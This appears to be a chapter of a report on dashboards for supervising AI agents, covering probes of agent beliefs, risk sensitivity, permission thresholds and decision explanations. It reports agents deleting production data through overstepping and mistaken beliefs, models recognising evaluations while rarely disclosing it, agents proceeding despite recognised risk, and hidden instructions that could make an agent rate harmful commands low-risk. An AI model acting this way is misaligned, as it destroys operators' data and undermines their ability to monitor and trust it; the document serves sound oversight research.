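
Crane had not known how much the token could do, so the operator's picture was wrong as well as the agent's. A display that compared the two could have missed the danger, so the facts had to come from the systems that hold them.

When Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it said it had guessed that the deletion would be "scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether the volume was shared between environments. This answer is weak evidence of the agent's picture of its surroundings, though Crane treats it as a confession. The agent wrote it after the outcome was clear, and a language model can produce a plausible reason whether or not it was the real one.

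The agent may have assumed that the volume belonged only to staging, or it may have had no representation of which environment the volume belonged to. Abdelwahab allows for both, writing that agents often don't distinguish production from staging, or have a mistaken model of the difference. A display should distinguish these cases. If it shows "staging", the person monitoring would need to check that against Railway's records, whereas "unknown" beside a deletion is already a reason to stop.

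An approval request containing only the agent's own account would have described a deletion in staging to fix a credential problem, assuming that account matched what the agent wrote later. Many engineers would have approved that request.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("'The database is destroyed. I am to blame': how an AI reported its mistake"; Antipov, 2026) describes a newer model, Claude Opus 5, making the same mistake in July 2026. The model confused a production environment with a test one, and backups saved only part of the data.

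### Object maps and probes

Some systems have a representation of their surroundings that a display can draw directly. Engineers design an automated car's software to keep a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a predicted path. Drawing this list on a screen produces an object map. Tesla's touchscreen shows such a map of the cars, lanes and pedestrians that the software has detected around the vehicle. The Tempe car kept a similar list but did not show it to the operator.

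An object map is useful even when it is wrong. *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) describes how the cars on a Tesla's screen sometimes flicker at a stop light and jump between lanes. Viégas and Wattenberg find this jarring but informative, since it reminds the driver that the software's model of the road is imperfect. A driver can check the map by looking at the road, but an engineer responsible for a server can't see its state directly, so the display also has to show the server's actual state alongside the agent's picture of it.

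As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. Nobody assigned meanings to these numbers, and the model has no list of objects that a display could draw. To find out whether the activations contain a particular piece of information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes them as input.

A common kind, the linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

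p = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of 2 gives about 88%. Researchers choose the weights by training the probe on examples with known labels, without changing the model, and then check the probe on examples they held back.

A probe that predicts its label accurately may still be of little use to an operator, because activations can contain information that has no effect on what the model does. Researchers can test for an effect by pushing the activations in the direction the probe found and seeing whether the model's output changes accordingly.

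Probes need access to the model's activations, which an engineer who rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. The model's provider would have to run the probe and pass on the result. Some newer methods translate activations into text instead of a probability.

### The case for AI dashboards

In a 2023 essay, Viégas and Wattenberg argue that AI systems should have dashboards, as cars and ovens do. They suggest that neural networks contain interpretable models of parts of the world, even when no engineer designed those models. If so, they reason, the state of those models is a natural thing to display.

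For the first step, the essay cites a language model that developed an implicit representation of the Othello board after being trained only on transcripts of games. The authors acknowledge an opposing view, that language models are a haphazard collection of statistics, and reply that a display needs only a few readable features that affect behaviour. They call their proposal tentative and untested.

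They expected two models to matter in almost any system. The User Model is the network's model of the person using it, such as their age or how much they know. The System Model is the network's model of itself, such as whether it is writing fiction or fact. A system built for one kind of work would also have models specific to that work. For the maintenance agent, one of these would be "live or test", which would probably matter more to the engineer than anything in the User Model.

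Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) write in *Dashboards for AI*, an extended version of the argument, that asking the system may not be enough, because there may be information about its internal processes that it can't or won't express. Reading those processes directly would also give people some knowledge that the system itself may not be able to use. They leave open whether a system could learn to fool the instrument, and recognise that malicious users might use the readings to steer a chatbot into harmful behaviour.

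Both versions suggest simple gauges and lights, and predict that the most important design decision will be which features to show. They also suggest bringing a normally unimportant feature to the user's attention when it changes suddenly. By that rule, a display for the maintenance agent could leave out the environment reading while it stays the same, and highlight it if it switches from "live" to "test" during a task.

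### TalkTuner

By 2025, the two authors' own laboratory had a working prototype. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, which shows a chatbot's model of its user beside the conversation. (This Chen is not the one who proposed the SAT model.) The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, and the dashboard covered the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

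To train the probes, the team needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew, so they generated 13,900 synthetic ones by having language models play users of each kind. They added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes on the 5,120 activations at its last word. On held-out conversations, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. Because the added sentence prompts the model to guess, the readings may partly reflect what it would infer if asked, not what it was already using.

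The team therefore tested whether the model's picture of the user affected its answers. They trained another set of probes on the end of the user's message and used these to push the model's activations towards one kind of user or another. They did this for 30 questions per attribute and had GPT-4 judge which answer suited which user. GPT-4 was correct on 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute. In one case, the chatbot had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the team set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

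Every attribute on the dashboard starts as "unknown". As the conversation continues, the display shows the most likely category for each attribute and a confidence percentage. Users can also pin an attribute to a value they choose and have the chatbot answer again.

Nineteen people asked a chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used the chatbot alone for one task, with the dashboard for another, and with the dashboard and its controls for the third. After six turns of conversation, the age, gender and education on the dashboard matched the participants' own descriptions 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, the match rate was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

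These percentages compare the display with the world, but a display of the agent's representation should be judged more on whether it matches that representation. If the chatbot takes a man for a woman, an accurate display will show "female". This happened to one participant, who kept getting suggestions for dresses and could see why on the dashboard. Chen and colleagues observed several such cases, where the reading was wrong about the person but consistent with the chatbot's behaviour. The participants could recognise the mistake immediately because they knew their own gender, but an engineer checking an agent's picture of a server doesn't have that advantage.

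The controls exposed errors that the readings alone would not have. Nearly half of the participants found biased answers, often by changing an attribute to see what would happen. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got eight days after lowering the socioeconomic status in the chatbot's model of the user. Three found that the chatbot gave more detailed answers when they set the gender to male. Participants trusted the chatbot more when its model of them was correct, but often trusted it less after noticing stereotypes.

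The study shows that people can understand such a display and want to use it, although five participants found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot inferred about them. The participants were few, highly educated and mostly from science or technology, and the team didn't measure whether the dashboard helped them complete their tasks better. The participants were also chatting with the system, not supervising an agent that acts between messages.

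In 2025, Viégas and Wattenberg took TalkTuner to a workshop at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Weaver (2025) reports in *Inside the Black Box* that some participants objected that certain probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and that a simple interface can obscure a complex system. The first objection has some force, since TalkTuner's probes were trained on users invented by language models. Proposals from the workshop included using real conversations, letting people see the traits a system infers about them, and giving companies incentives to open up their models.

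A probe for the maintenance agent would have a related problem. Suppose researchers trained it on sessions from live and test servers, each labelled with the server's true type. If the agent identified the server correctly in every session, the probe would score well whether it had learned to detect the agent's representation or only clues about the server that the agent overlooks. To distinguish between the two, the researchers would need sessions in which the agent was mistaken, such as one with a misleading configuration file, and would have to check that the probe's reading matched the agent's mistaken belief. TalkTuner's mistaken readings provided some evidence of this kind by accident.

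### Whether the agent takes its situation to be a test

An agent's picture of its surroundings can include whether they are real. Developers and governments test models in simulated settings, and a model may mistake a real setting for one of these tests. This differs from mistaking a live server for its test copy, because the test copy is still part of the company's real systems. Either mistake can lead an agent to treat real damage as harmless.

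The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before their release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), this testing indicates that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

An operator can't rely on an agent to say when it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. These figures don't show how often the model would suspect a test during real work, which is what the operator of a deployed agent would want to know. The gap between recognition and disclosure may also overstate how much the model left unsaid, because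 a model might be able to recognise a test without the question affecting its work. Even so, a display that relied on the agent to report its suspicions would usually show nothing.

Whether an agent thinks it is being tested matters to operators because they often use its behavior in tests to decide how closely to watch it. If it behaved well partly because it thought it was being tested, it may behave differently on the live system, so an operator would rely less on the test results. If it mistakes the live system for a simulation, it may accept damage that it would otherwise avoid, so an operator would pause it.

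A probe could in principle show the engineer whether the agent takes its situation to be a test, but it would share the weakness of the probe for live and test servers. Test sessions often differ from real ones in wording and format, so a probe trained to separate them might detect those differences instead of what the agent takes its situation to be. Correcting the agent is also harder than correcting a mistake about a server. The engineer can point the agent to the list of servers, but telling it "this is real" gives it little evidence, because a test could contain the same message.

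## How much risk the agent will accept

An agent that understands its situation can still choose badly by accepting a risk that its operator would refuse. Suppose the maintenance agent knows that it is on the live server and that the old files are the only backups, but deletes them anyway because the update will probably succeed. Correcting its beliefs about the server would not help, because they are already accurate.

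### Danger, uncertainty and risk sensitivity

An engineer who calls an agent's action "risky" could be talking about any of these:

- **Danger** is how likely the action is to cause harm, and how severe the harm would be.
- **Uncertainty** is what the agent does not know, such as whether an update fails once in ten attempts or once in a thousand.
- **Risk sensitivity** is how strongly the agent avoids or accepts a chance of bad outcomes when the average outcome is the same.

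Danger depends on the action and its setting, not on the agent's risk sensitivity. Danger also differs from uncertainty. If 50 of the last 1,000 updates failed, the agent can estimate the danger quite precisely, even though it can't tell whether the next update will fail.

Suppose two agents each delete the only backups, and the engineer sees the same command from both. One agent is cautious and would never knowingly destroy a last copy, but it wrongly believes that another backup exists. The other knows there is no other backup and takes the chance.

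The cautious agent needs the missing fact. Making it more cautious would slow its other work without preventing this deletion, because the deletion appears safe without that fact. The reckless agent already has the fact, so it needs a stricter setting or a rule against such deletions. A warning about the command lets the engineer stop either agent but doesn't show which correction to make.

*OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a test of agents that use risky third-party add-ons, separates the same two failures. Some agents run the harmful step with no sign of recognising the risk. Others detect and report the risk but go ahead anyway, or report it only after the damage is done.

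Excessive caution can be just as ambiguous. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), which measures needless defensive work by coding agents, counts a precaution as unnecessary if it goes beyond what the evidence in the task calls for. If the maintenance agent makes a third backup when two tested ones exist, it may be overcautious or may have overlooked the first two.

To tell these cases apart, the engineer needs to see how dangerous the agent thought the action was, preferably in a record made before it acted.

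### Two measures of risk sensitivity

Suppose a program on the live server fails and the agent can repair it in two ways. The safe repair costs 20 minutes of downtime. The quick one costs 2 minutes with probability 0.95, but with probability 0.05 it goes wrong and costs 300 minutes. Its average cost is:

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 300 = 16.9 minutes

A risk-neutral agent considers only the average, so it takes the quick repair. A risk-averse agent gives extra weight to the five-hour outage, and there are two common ways to express how much.

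**Conditional value at risk** is the average outcome across the worst cases, and the designer chooses what share of cases to include. In the worst 5% of cases, the quick repair takes 300 minutes and the safe one takes 20, so an agent that weighs only those cases chooses the safe repair. In the worst 10%, the quick repair takes 300 minutes in half of those cases and 2 minutes in the other half, for an average of 151. The agent chooses the quick repair only if it averages over more than about the worst 83% of cases.

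**The entropic measure** takes every case into account but inflates the large costs:

(1/θ) ln E[exp(θC)]

C is the delay in minutes. The exponential function, exp, increases long delays far more than short ones. E is the probability-weighted average of the results. Taking the natural logarithm, ln, and dividing by θ converts that average back to minutes. The result is the certain delay the agent would find exactly as bad as the gamble.

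The number θ (theta) sets how strongly the agent avoids risk. The measure approaches the ordinary average as θ nears zero and the worst case as θ grows. A negative θ means the agent seeks risk.

| θ per minute | The quick repair counts as | The agent takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0 | 16.9 minutes | The quick repair |
| 0.001 | 19.2 minutes | The quick repair |
| 0.0013 | 20.0 minutes | Either |
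| 0.002 | 22.0 minutes | The safe repair |
| 0.01 | 68.0 minutes | The safe repair |

These measures can lead to different choices. If every duration were ten times longer, an agent with a θ of 0.001 would switch to the safe repair, while an agent that uses conditional value at risk would not change its choice. Conditional value at risk also ignores differences outside the worst cases. An agent that weighs only the worst 5% would rate the quick repair the same whether it usually took 2 minutes or 19.

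Few engineers could judge whether a θ of 0.0013 suits their company, and the number changes to 0.078 if they measure downtime in hours instead of minutes. A display could express the same setting as a trade: "Accepts a 1-in-20 chance of a five-hour outage to save 18 minutes."

The repair example also shows how a false belief can hide an agent's caution. Suppose an agent weighs only the worst 5% of cases but wrongly believes that the quick repair goes wrong once in a thousand times. It calculates that those cases average about 8 minutes, so it chooses the quick repair, just as a risk-neutral agent with the correct probability would.

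Uncertainty about the chance of failure matters too. A risk-neutral agent would switch to the safe repair if that chance were just over 6%, and an estimate of 5% based on a few dozen past repairs is too imprecise to show which repair is better on average.

### What a display could show

Some driver-assistance systems offer driving profiles, from relaxed to assertive, that change how much distance the car keeps and how readily it changes lanes. The operator could choose from similar profiles for the maintenance agent, each with an example of a trade-off the agent would accept.

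The examples matter because people may not know their own attitude to risk. In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments* (2023), 82 people chose paths for a robot, and their choices did not match how they had rated themselves. Prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, fitted their choices better than average risk or conditional value at risk did. An engineer who picks "balanced" from a menu may therefore reject the trade-offs that come with it.

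A language model's risk setting is often just an instruction. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) prompted models to play a cautious investor planning for retirement or an aggressive young trader. A display that repeats such an instruction shows what the operator asked for, which may not be what the agent does.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, give a reason for doubt. They shifted the activations of four small open models in directions derived from descriptions of risk-taking people or of broad personality traits. Then they had the models answer personality and risk questionnaires and play two games in which a player can keep going for more reward at the risk of losing it.

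These directions clearly changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed their choices in the games in none of 40 combinations. Directions derived from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 combinations but had only weak effects on the answers. Asking an agent how cautious it is therefore provides weak evidence of what it will do, though larger models may be more consistent.

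**The threshold for asking permission.** OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, rates each action as low, medium, high or unknown risk (*Security & Action Confirmation*). The operator chooses the level at which the agent must ask. At the recommended setting, it asks about high-risk and unknown actions and carries out the rest. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) explains that the rating is separate from the decision to ask, so an operator can make the agent ask more often without changing how it rates actions.

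Lowering the risk threshold at which an agent must ask for approval stops more dangerous actions but also more harmless ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) scored 125 agent actions from 0 to 100 and measured this trade-off at different thresholds. The results depend on one author's judgement of which actions were really dangerous. More requests help only if the operator reads them, and Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent Claude Code accept 93% of permission prompts.

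The threshold determines when the agent hands a decision to a person, not how sensitive the agent is to risk. If both repairs count as medium risk, an agent that always gambles and one that never does would both go ahead without asking.

Each choice the agent makes between a safe option and a gamble gives evidence about θ, its attitude to risk. If the agent expects the quick repair to fail 5% of the time and takes the safe one instead, its θ is above 0.0013. If it takes the safe repair even when it expects the quick one to fail only 1% of the time, its θ is above about 0.01. After many such choices, software could show the engineer a range for θ.

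This works only if the agent records its estimate of the danger before it chooses. Otherwise, a risk-neutral agent that expects a failure rate of 10% would look cautious. The agent must also base its choice on that estimate.

### Measuring language models' risk preferences

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) measured perceived danger separately from choice. Six models and 100 people steered a drone, decided how urgently patients needed care and invested money. They rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five levels of caution. The researchers defined an agent's risk attitude as the average boldness of its decisions across the whole range of danger ratings.

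Five of the six models kept almost the same order from boldest to most cautious in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the exception: it was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement across all tasks with Grok 4 excluded. In the drone task, the models rated the danger only after finishing, so the outcome may have influenced their ratings. The models differed less from one another than people did.

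A model's attitude to risk can change even when the order is stable. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of a higher or lower one. They varied the sure amount to find where a model switched between the two. A model that takes a sure 8 tokens over a gamble worth 10 on average is avoiding risk.

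Across OpenAI's full-size models, the switching point rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The second figure counts as risk-neutral because the sure amounts rose in whole-token steps. Newer models were also mostly less sensitive to wording. Rephrasing the question or changing the order of the options made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6 and almost none to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

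Claude Opus 5 was less stable. Its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. The paper's text calls Claude Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but the paper's figures show the opposite.

The researchers suspect that newer models are stable because they calculate the average for each option and choose the option with the better one. Older models usually calculated the averages correctly too, but more often chose against them because of details of the situation. An agent that always follows the average is predictable, but it would take the quick repair even when a five-hour outage would be disastrous for the company.

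Several findings count against showing one fixed number for an agent's attitude:

- **Stakes.** As the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, Claude Sonnet 5 went from giving up about 10% of a gamble's average value for certainty to giving up 24%. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from about 5% to 15%. A trial with small sums would underestimate their caution with large ones.
- **Who benefits.** Opus 5 switched at 9.10 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.98 when choosing for a person. Four of the nine models tested made no such distinction.
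- **The situation.** Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios, while most other models stayed close to neutral in nearly all of them.

Neither measure fits the effect of stakes well. Under conditional value at risk, multiplying all the payoffs by the same amount would change nothing. Under the entropic measure with a fixed θ, a model that gave up 5% at $10 would give up about a third at $100. A display of an agent's risk attitude should therefore state the kind of decision and the stakes used to measure it.

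Apparent risk aversion may also have another explanation. In one scenario, Opus 5 could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take an even chance of making 80 or 10 that way. It preferred the guaranteed 14 and wrote that it didn't value independent decision-making for its own sake. If that was the real reason, the model wasn't avoiding a gamble over something it valued.

Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. In the same scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first, which suggests that the wording triggered the refusals.

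All these gambles had even odds, so they don't show how the models would treat a 5% chance of a five-hour outage. The operator of a maintenance agent most needs to know about rare, severe failures like this. The researchers also don't know whether choices between lotteries predict what an agent does during real work.

### The ratings that coding agents attach to actions

Current coding agents seldom show how much risk they will accept, but several rate the danger of individual actions. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compared the source code of 11 agents as of July 2026 and found that OpenHands can have the same model propose an action and rate its danger, while OpenAI's Codex can use a separate reviewer. OpenCode and Mistral Vibe have no risk-rating model and rely on permission rules and the operator's choices.

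A self-rating has the same weakness as the agent's account of its surroundings. If the maintenance agent wrongly believes that another backup exists, it will probably rate the deletion as low-risk. Instructions can also change the rating. A demonstration in the OpenHands documentation uses a prompt to print "hello world" and mark this harmless command as high-risk. Someone could hide an instruction to mark a harmful command as low-risk in a file that the agent reads.

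OpenHands acknowledges that the model can be manipulated and offers checks that match commands against fixed patterns. An operator can combine the methods and use the highest risk rating.

In Codex, a second agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox, the restricted area where Codex normally works. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer sees the conversation, the tool results and the exact request, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. It can therefore judge the command but may be unable to tell whether a dangerous request comes from a false belief or from recklessness.

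*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the use of auto-review at OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 720 needed review, and the reviewer denied seven. In a separate test on artificial cases of overeager behaviour, such as irreversible operations, the reviewer correctly denied 90.3% and let the rest through.

### What a single score hides

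The most basic problem with a single risk score is that it doesn't separate probability from severity. A guaranteed 15-minute outage and a 5% chance of a 300-minute outage have the same expected downtime, 15 minutes, but a company might accept the first every week and never the second. The scoring guide in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) gives agents the same score, 1 on a scale from 0 to 3, for actions that "likely" led to mild harm and actions that "possibly" led to severe harm.

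A score can also mix different kinds of harm. *SafePred* (2026), which describes a system that predicts the consequences of an agent's actions, gives the example of an edit that scored 0.8 for risk, above the limit of 0.7. The edit would have left a security hole open and broken the application, but the policy it violated was about staying on task. An operator who saw only the score couldn't tell whether to worry about an attack, an outage or wasted work.

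The number also doesn't show whether anyone can undo the action. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* treats reversibility as a separate factor, alongside the stakes and what the agent's design lets it do.

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer can approve a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised it. According to the blog post *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026), the reviewer's output has separate fields for the risk level, the user's authorisation and the rationale. Keeping risk and authorisation separate is sensible because a deletion destroys the same data whether or not the engineer asked for it. If authorisation lowered the risk score, an engineer who had asked for the wrong deletion would get a weaker warning.

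Some systems keep more detail. *AgentTrust* (2026) records a category, a severity and the supporting evidence for each risk it finds in an action, then uses the highest severity as the overall level. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) separates the estimated probability that an action falls under a rule from what should happen if it does. For example, it recommends that, by default, the system block permanent deletions but ask about changes to a live system.

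For the quick repair, a display could replace "medium risk" with a few facts:

| Question | Answer for the quick repair |
| --- | --- |
| What could go wrong? | The live website goes offline |
| How likely is it? | 5%, based on 2 failures in 40 repairs |
| How bad would it be? | 300 minutes offline, instead of 2 |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, but the 300 minutes include the time to do so |
| Has the operator allowed it? | Repairs yes; outages over 30 minutes no |
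| What is the alternative? | The safe repair, 20 minutes offline |

The engineer can now see that the estimate is based on only two failures and that the repair might break a limit they set. The first four rows describe the danger and the evidence for it. If the agent proposes this repair while knowing about the alternative, that choice shows its risk sensitivity.

### Almost no direct tests

A brief search found no experiment that showed operators an agent's risk sensitivity and measured whether they supervised it better. In the nearest study, *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), a robot used a model of its human partner's attitude to risk while they stacked cups. The pairs finished faster because the robot correctly predicted that the person would build the stable tower instead of the more efficient but unstable one. This suggests a partner's risk attitude is worth knowing, but the robot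 used it in a calculation, whereas an operator would have to read it on a screen and apply it.

A direct test could use the two agents that delete the only backups. Some operators would see only the command and a risk rating, while others would also see each agent's estimate of the danger and its risk setting. Researchers could then measure whether the second group was more likely to give the mistaken agent the missing fact and to tighten the reckless agent's limits.

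## The reasons for a recent decision

Suppose the maintenance agent has to make room for an update on a nearly full live server. It could copy the old database backups to another storage system before removing them, which would take 40 minutes. Instead, it deletes them immediately. A minute later, the engineer looks at the display and wants to know why. There are at least four kinds of answer:

| Term | Meaning | In this decision |
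| --- | --- | --- |
| Salient factor | A feature of the situation that had a large influence on the decision | The disk was 96% full |
| Reason | A factor together with why it counted for or against the action | The disk was 96% full, so deleting the files let the update start at once |
| Cause | Anything that helped to bring about the decision, whether or not the agent weighed it | Deletion came first in the agent's list of options |
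| Justification | Something that makes the action right, whether or not it influenced the agent | A tested copy of the backups exists elsewhere |

All the salient factors in an agent's decision are causes of it, but some are not reasons for it. For example, the order of a list can affect which item an agent deletes, even though it is not a reason to delete or keep any of them. A factor also becomes a reason only when someone explains why it mattered, since a full disk could be a reason to delete something or to postpone the update. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) provides this explanation by pairing the immediate trigger of an action with the rewards the action leads to, which stand in for the agent's goals.

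The engineer needs to know the justification to decide what to do about this deletion, and the reasons and causes to decide what to do about the agent. If a tested copy exists, the company has lost nothing. But the agent never looked for one, so it may delete the only copy next time.

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that issues a refund without good justification when a customer asks about a delayed delivery. Nothing fails and the customer may be pleased, so a search for errors would find nothing. The main factor in the decision is a stored memory of an earlier refund that earned a high rating.

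### Ranking the inputs by influence

Qian and colleagues found that memory with attribution, which gives each input a score for its influence on an action. Their method replays the agent's history to the model one step at a time. After each step, it calculates how likely the model would be to produce the action that the agent eventually took. The step's score is the gain in the logarithm of that probability:

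gain = ln p(action, given the history so far) − ln p(action, given the history before this step)

If the probability of the deletion rises from 2% to 40% when the agent reads the disk measurement, the gain is ln(0.40 / 0.02), or about 3.0. The method then tests individual sentences within the highest-scoring steps.

The researchers tested this on eight cases they constructed. In one, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring step was the user's message that an expensive laptop, bought against the assistant's advice, had paid for itself. These cases show that the method can find such a step, but not how often it would in real work.

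A single ranking can also mix up the answers to different questions. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that cancels a reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while the reservation number came from the customer's first request. The paper's system therefore takes both an action and a question about it. An operator who asks why the maintenance agent deleted anything might be shown only the disk measurement, and would have to ask why it chose that directory to learn that an outdated script supplied the wrong path.

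Liu and colleagues' system uses small open models to analyse the record, so it works even when an engineer rents the agent's model and can't see its probabilities. It identified the correct source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best large commercial model they tested. That is useful for an investigation, but an operator who saw only the top source would see the wrong one more than a third of the time. Liu and colleagues also say their system traces an action to the visible record, not to causes inside the model.

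Even a correct score identifies only a factor in the decision, and people tend to supply the reason themselves. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a system. They found that the explanations researchers drew from these maps were often subjective and impossible to disprove. Atrey and colleagues propose treating such an explanation as a hypothesis and testing it by changing the situation. For example, if the display highlights the disk measurement, the engineer could rerun the decision in a test environment with a half-empty disk and see whether the agent still deletes the backups.

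### What the agent writes

The easiest explanation to get is the agent's written reasoning. It can connect a factor to a goal and include alternatives, which a score can't. However, the stated reason may not be the one that drove the decision. For example, an agent whose choice depended on the order of a list is unlikely to write that down.

Written reasoning can also mix reasons with justifications. Suppose the maintenance agent writes, "These files are old, and other backups exist." The files' age may have influenced the decision, while the claim about backups may be a guess that makes the decision sound better. A display can help by marking whether the agent wrote a reason before or after it acted. The PocketOS agent, for instance, wrote its account of the deletion after the damage was known.

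### Splitting the value of an action by goal

Some agents calculate a value for each action before choosing. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and the value of an action is the total future reward the agent expects after taking it. Comparing these totals shows which action the agent prefers, but not why.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, divide the reward into meaningful types and have the agent learn a separate value for each. The separate values add up to the overall one:

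Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … 

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and each numbered Q is the value for one type of reward. To explain why the agent chose action a over an alternative b, the method subtracts the values one type at a time:

Δ₁ = Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, b)

This answers a contrastive question, "Why this rather than that?" Suppose the maintenance agent had learned its values this way, and copying the backups first was the runner-up:

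| Goal | Deleting now, compared with copying first | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | +6 | The update starts 40 minutes sooner |
| Cost | +1 | The company pays for no extra storage |
| Data safety | −4 | Nobody can restore these backups |
| Compliance | −1 | Company rules require keeping them for a year |
| Total | +2 | |

With many goals, such a table would overwhelm a reader, so Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. The method adds advantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds the total of the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 4 + 1 = 5 and speed contributes 6, so speed alone is sufficient.

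A display that stopped there would read "Deleted old backups: faster". This is true and enough to explain the agent's preference, but it omits the four-point loss in data safety. The engineer would see the same message if the agent had saved the same time by clearing worthless temporary files.

Leaving out the loss sometimes does little harm. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two moves in the video game Gopher, where the chosen move gained 0.396 on one type of reward and lost only 0.047 on another. But if a display never shows losses, the operator can't distinguish such a decision from the deletion of the backups.

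Juozapaitis and colleagues' full method also gives reasons against the decision. It removes the smallest advantage from the sufficient set, then finds the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs what remains. These disadvantages show why the agent needed every advantage in the sufficient set. In the example, removing speed leaves a total advantage of zero, so any one disadvantage is enough. The method picks the largest, data safety.

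### Why show the strongest reason against

Seeing the reason against a decision lets an operator check whether they agree with the trade-off. Here, the agent judged that six points for speed outweighed four points for data safety. If the engineer gives data safety twice the weight, the total becomes 6 + 1 − 8 − 1 = −2, and copying first is the better choice. An engineer who knows only that deletion was faster has no reason to question the decision.

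The maintenance agent's display could therefore read: "Deleted old backups instead of copying them first. For: update starts 40 minutes sooner. Against: nobody can restore these backups." The engineer may still have time to recover the files, and can change the agent's instructions before the next update. If the same text appeared in an approval request, the engineer could prevent the deletion.

The ship display that Jose and colleagues tested had the opposite design. It showed only the proposed route's main advantage over an alternative, so an officer using it would have to look elsewhere for the route's disadvantages.

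Showing one reason against still leaves some gaps:

- **Rules.** Compliance lost only one point, so the display would omit it. But if the one-year rule is a legal duty, the engineer would not trade it for speed at all. The display should report any broken rule, however small its score.
- **False beliefs.** The −4 is the agent's estimate. As with an agent's rating of its own risk, a false belief that another copy exists would make the warning disappear.
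- **Missing alternatives.** The runner-up is only the second-best option the agent considered. If the agent never thought of deleting temporary files instead, no comparison would show that a fast and safe option existed. The operator should be able to ask about an alternative of their own.

The values can also be wrong about what the agent will do. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested an older learning method that trains the value for each goal as if the agent would pursue only that goal from then on. In a simple grid world, an agent trained this way stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its separate values showed why, since they included gold that the agent expected to collect later but never went to get. The researchers' own method instead bases each value on what the agent as a whole would do next. They proved that this method arrives at the correct values for problems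 small enough to store every value in a table.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines reward decomposition, which explains single decisions, with summaries of an agent's general behaviour. It uses the older method and reports that an agent in a highway-driving simulation learned about as well as one with undivided rewards. This suggests that the agent drives well, but its separate values could still misrepresent what it will do.

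Most language-model agents have no separate values of this kind. A designer can ask the model to score each option for speed, cost and safety, but those scores are part of the agent's written reasoning and share its weaknesses.

### How many reasons, and what if they overlap?

A sensible default is to show one reason for the decision and one against, with the full comparison available on request. But if ten advantages worth one point each outweigh one disadvantage worth nine, the decision depended on all ten, and showing only one would misrepresent it. In that case, the display could show that many small advantages outweighed one large disadvantage, and name the disadvantage.

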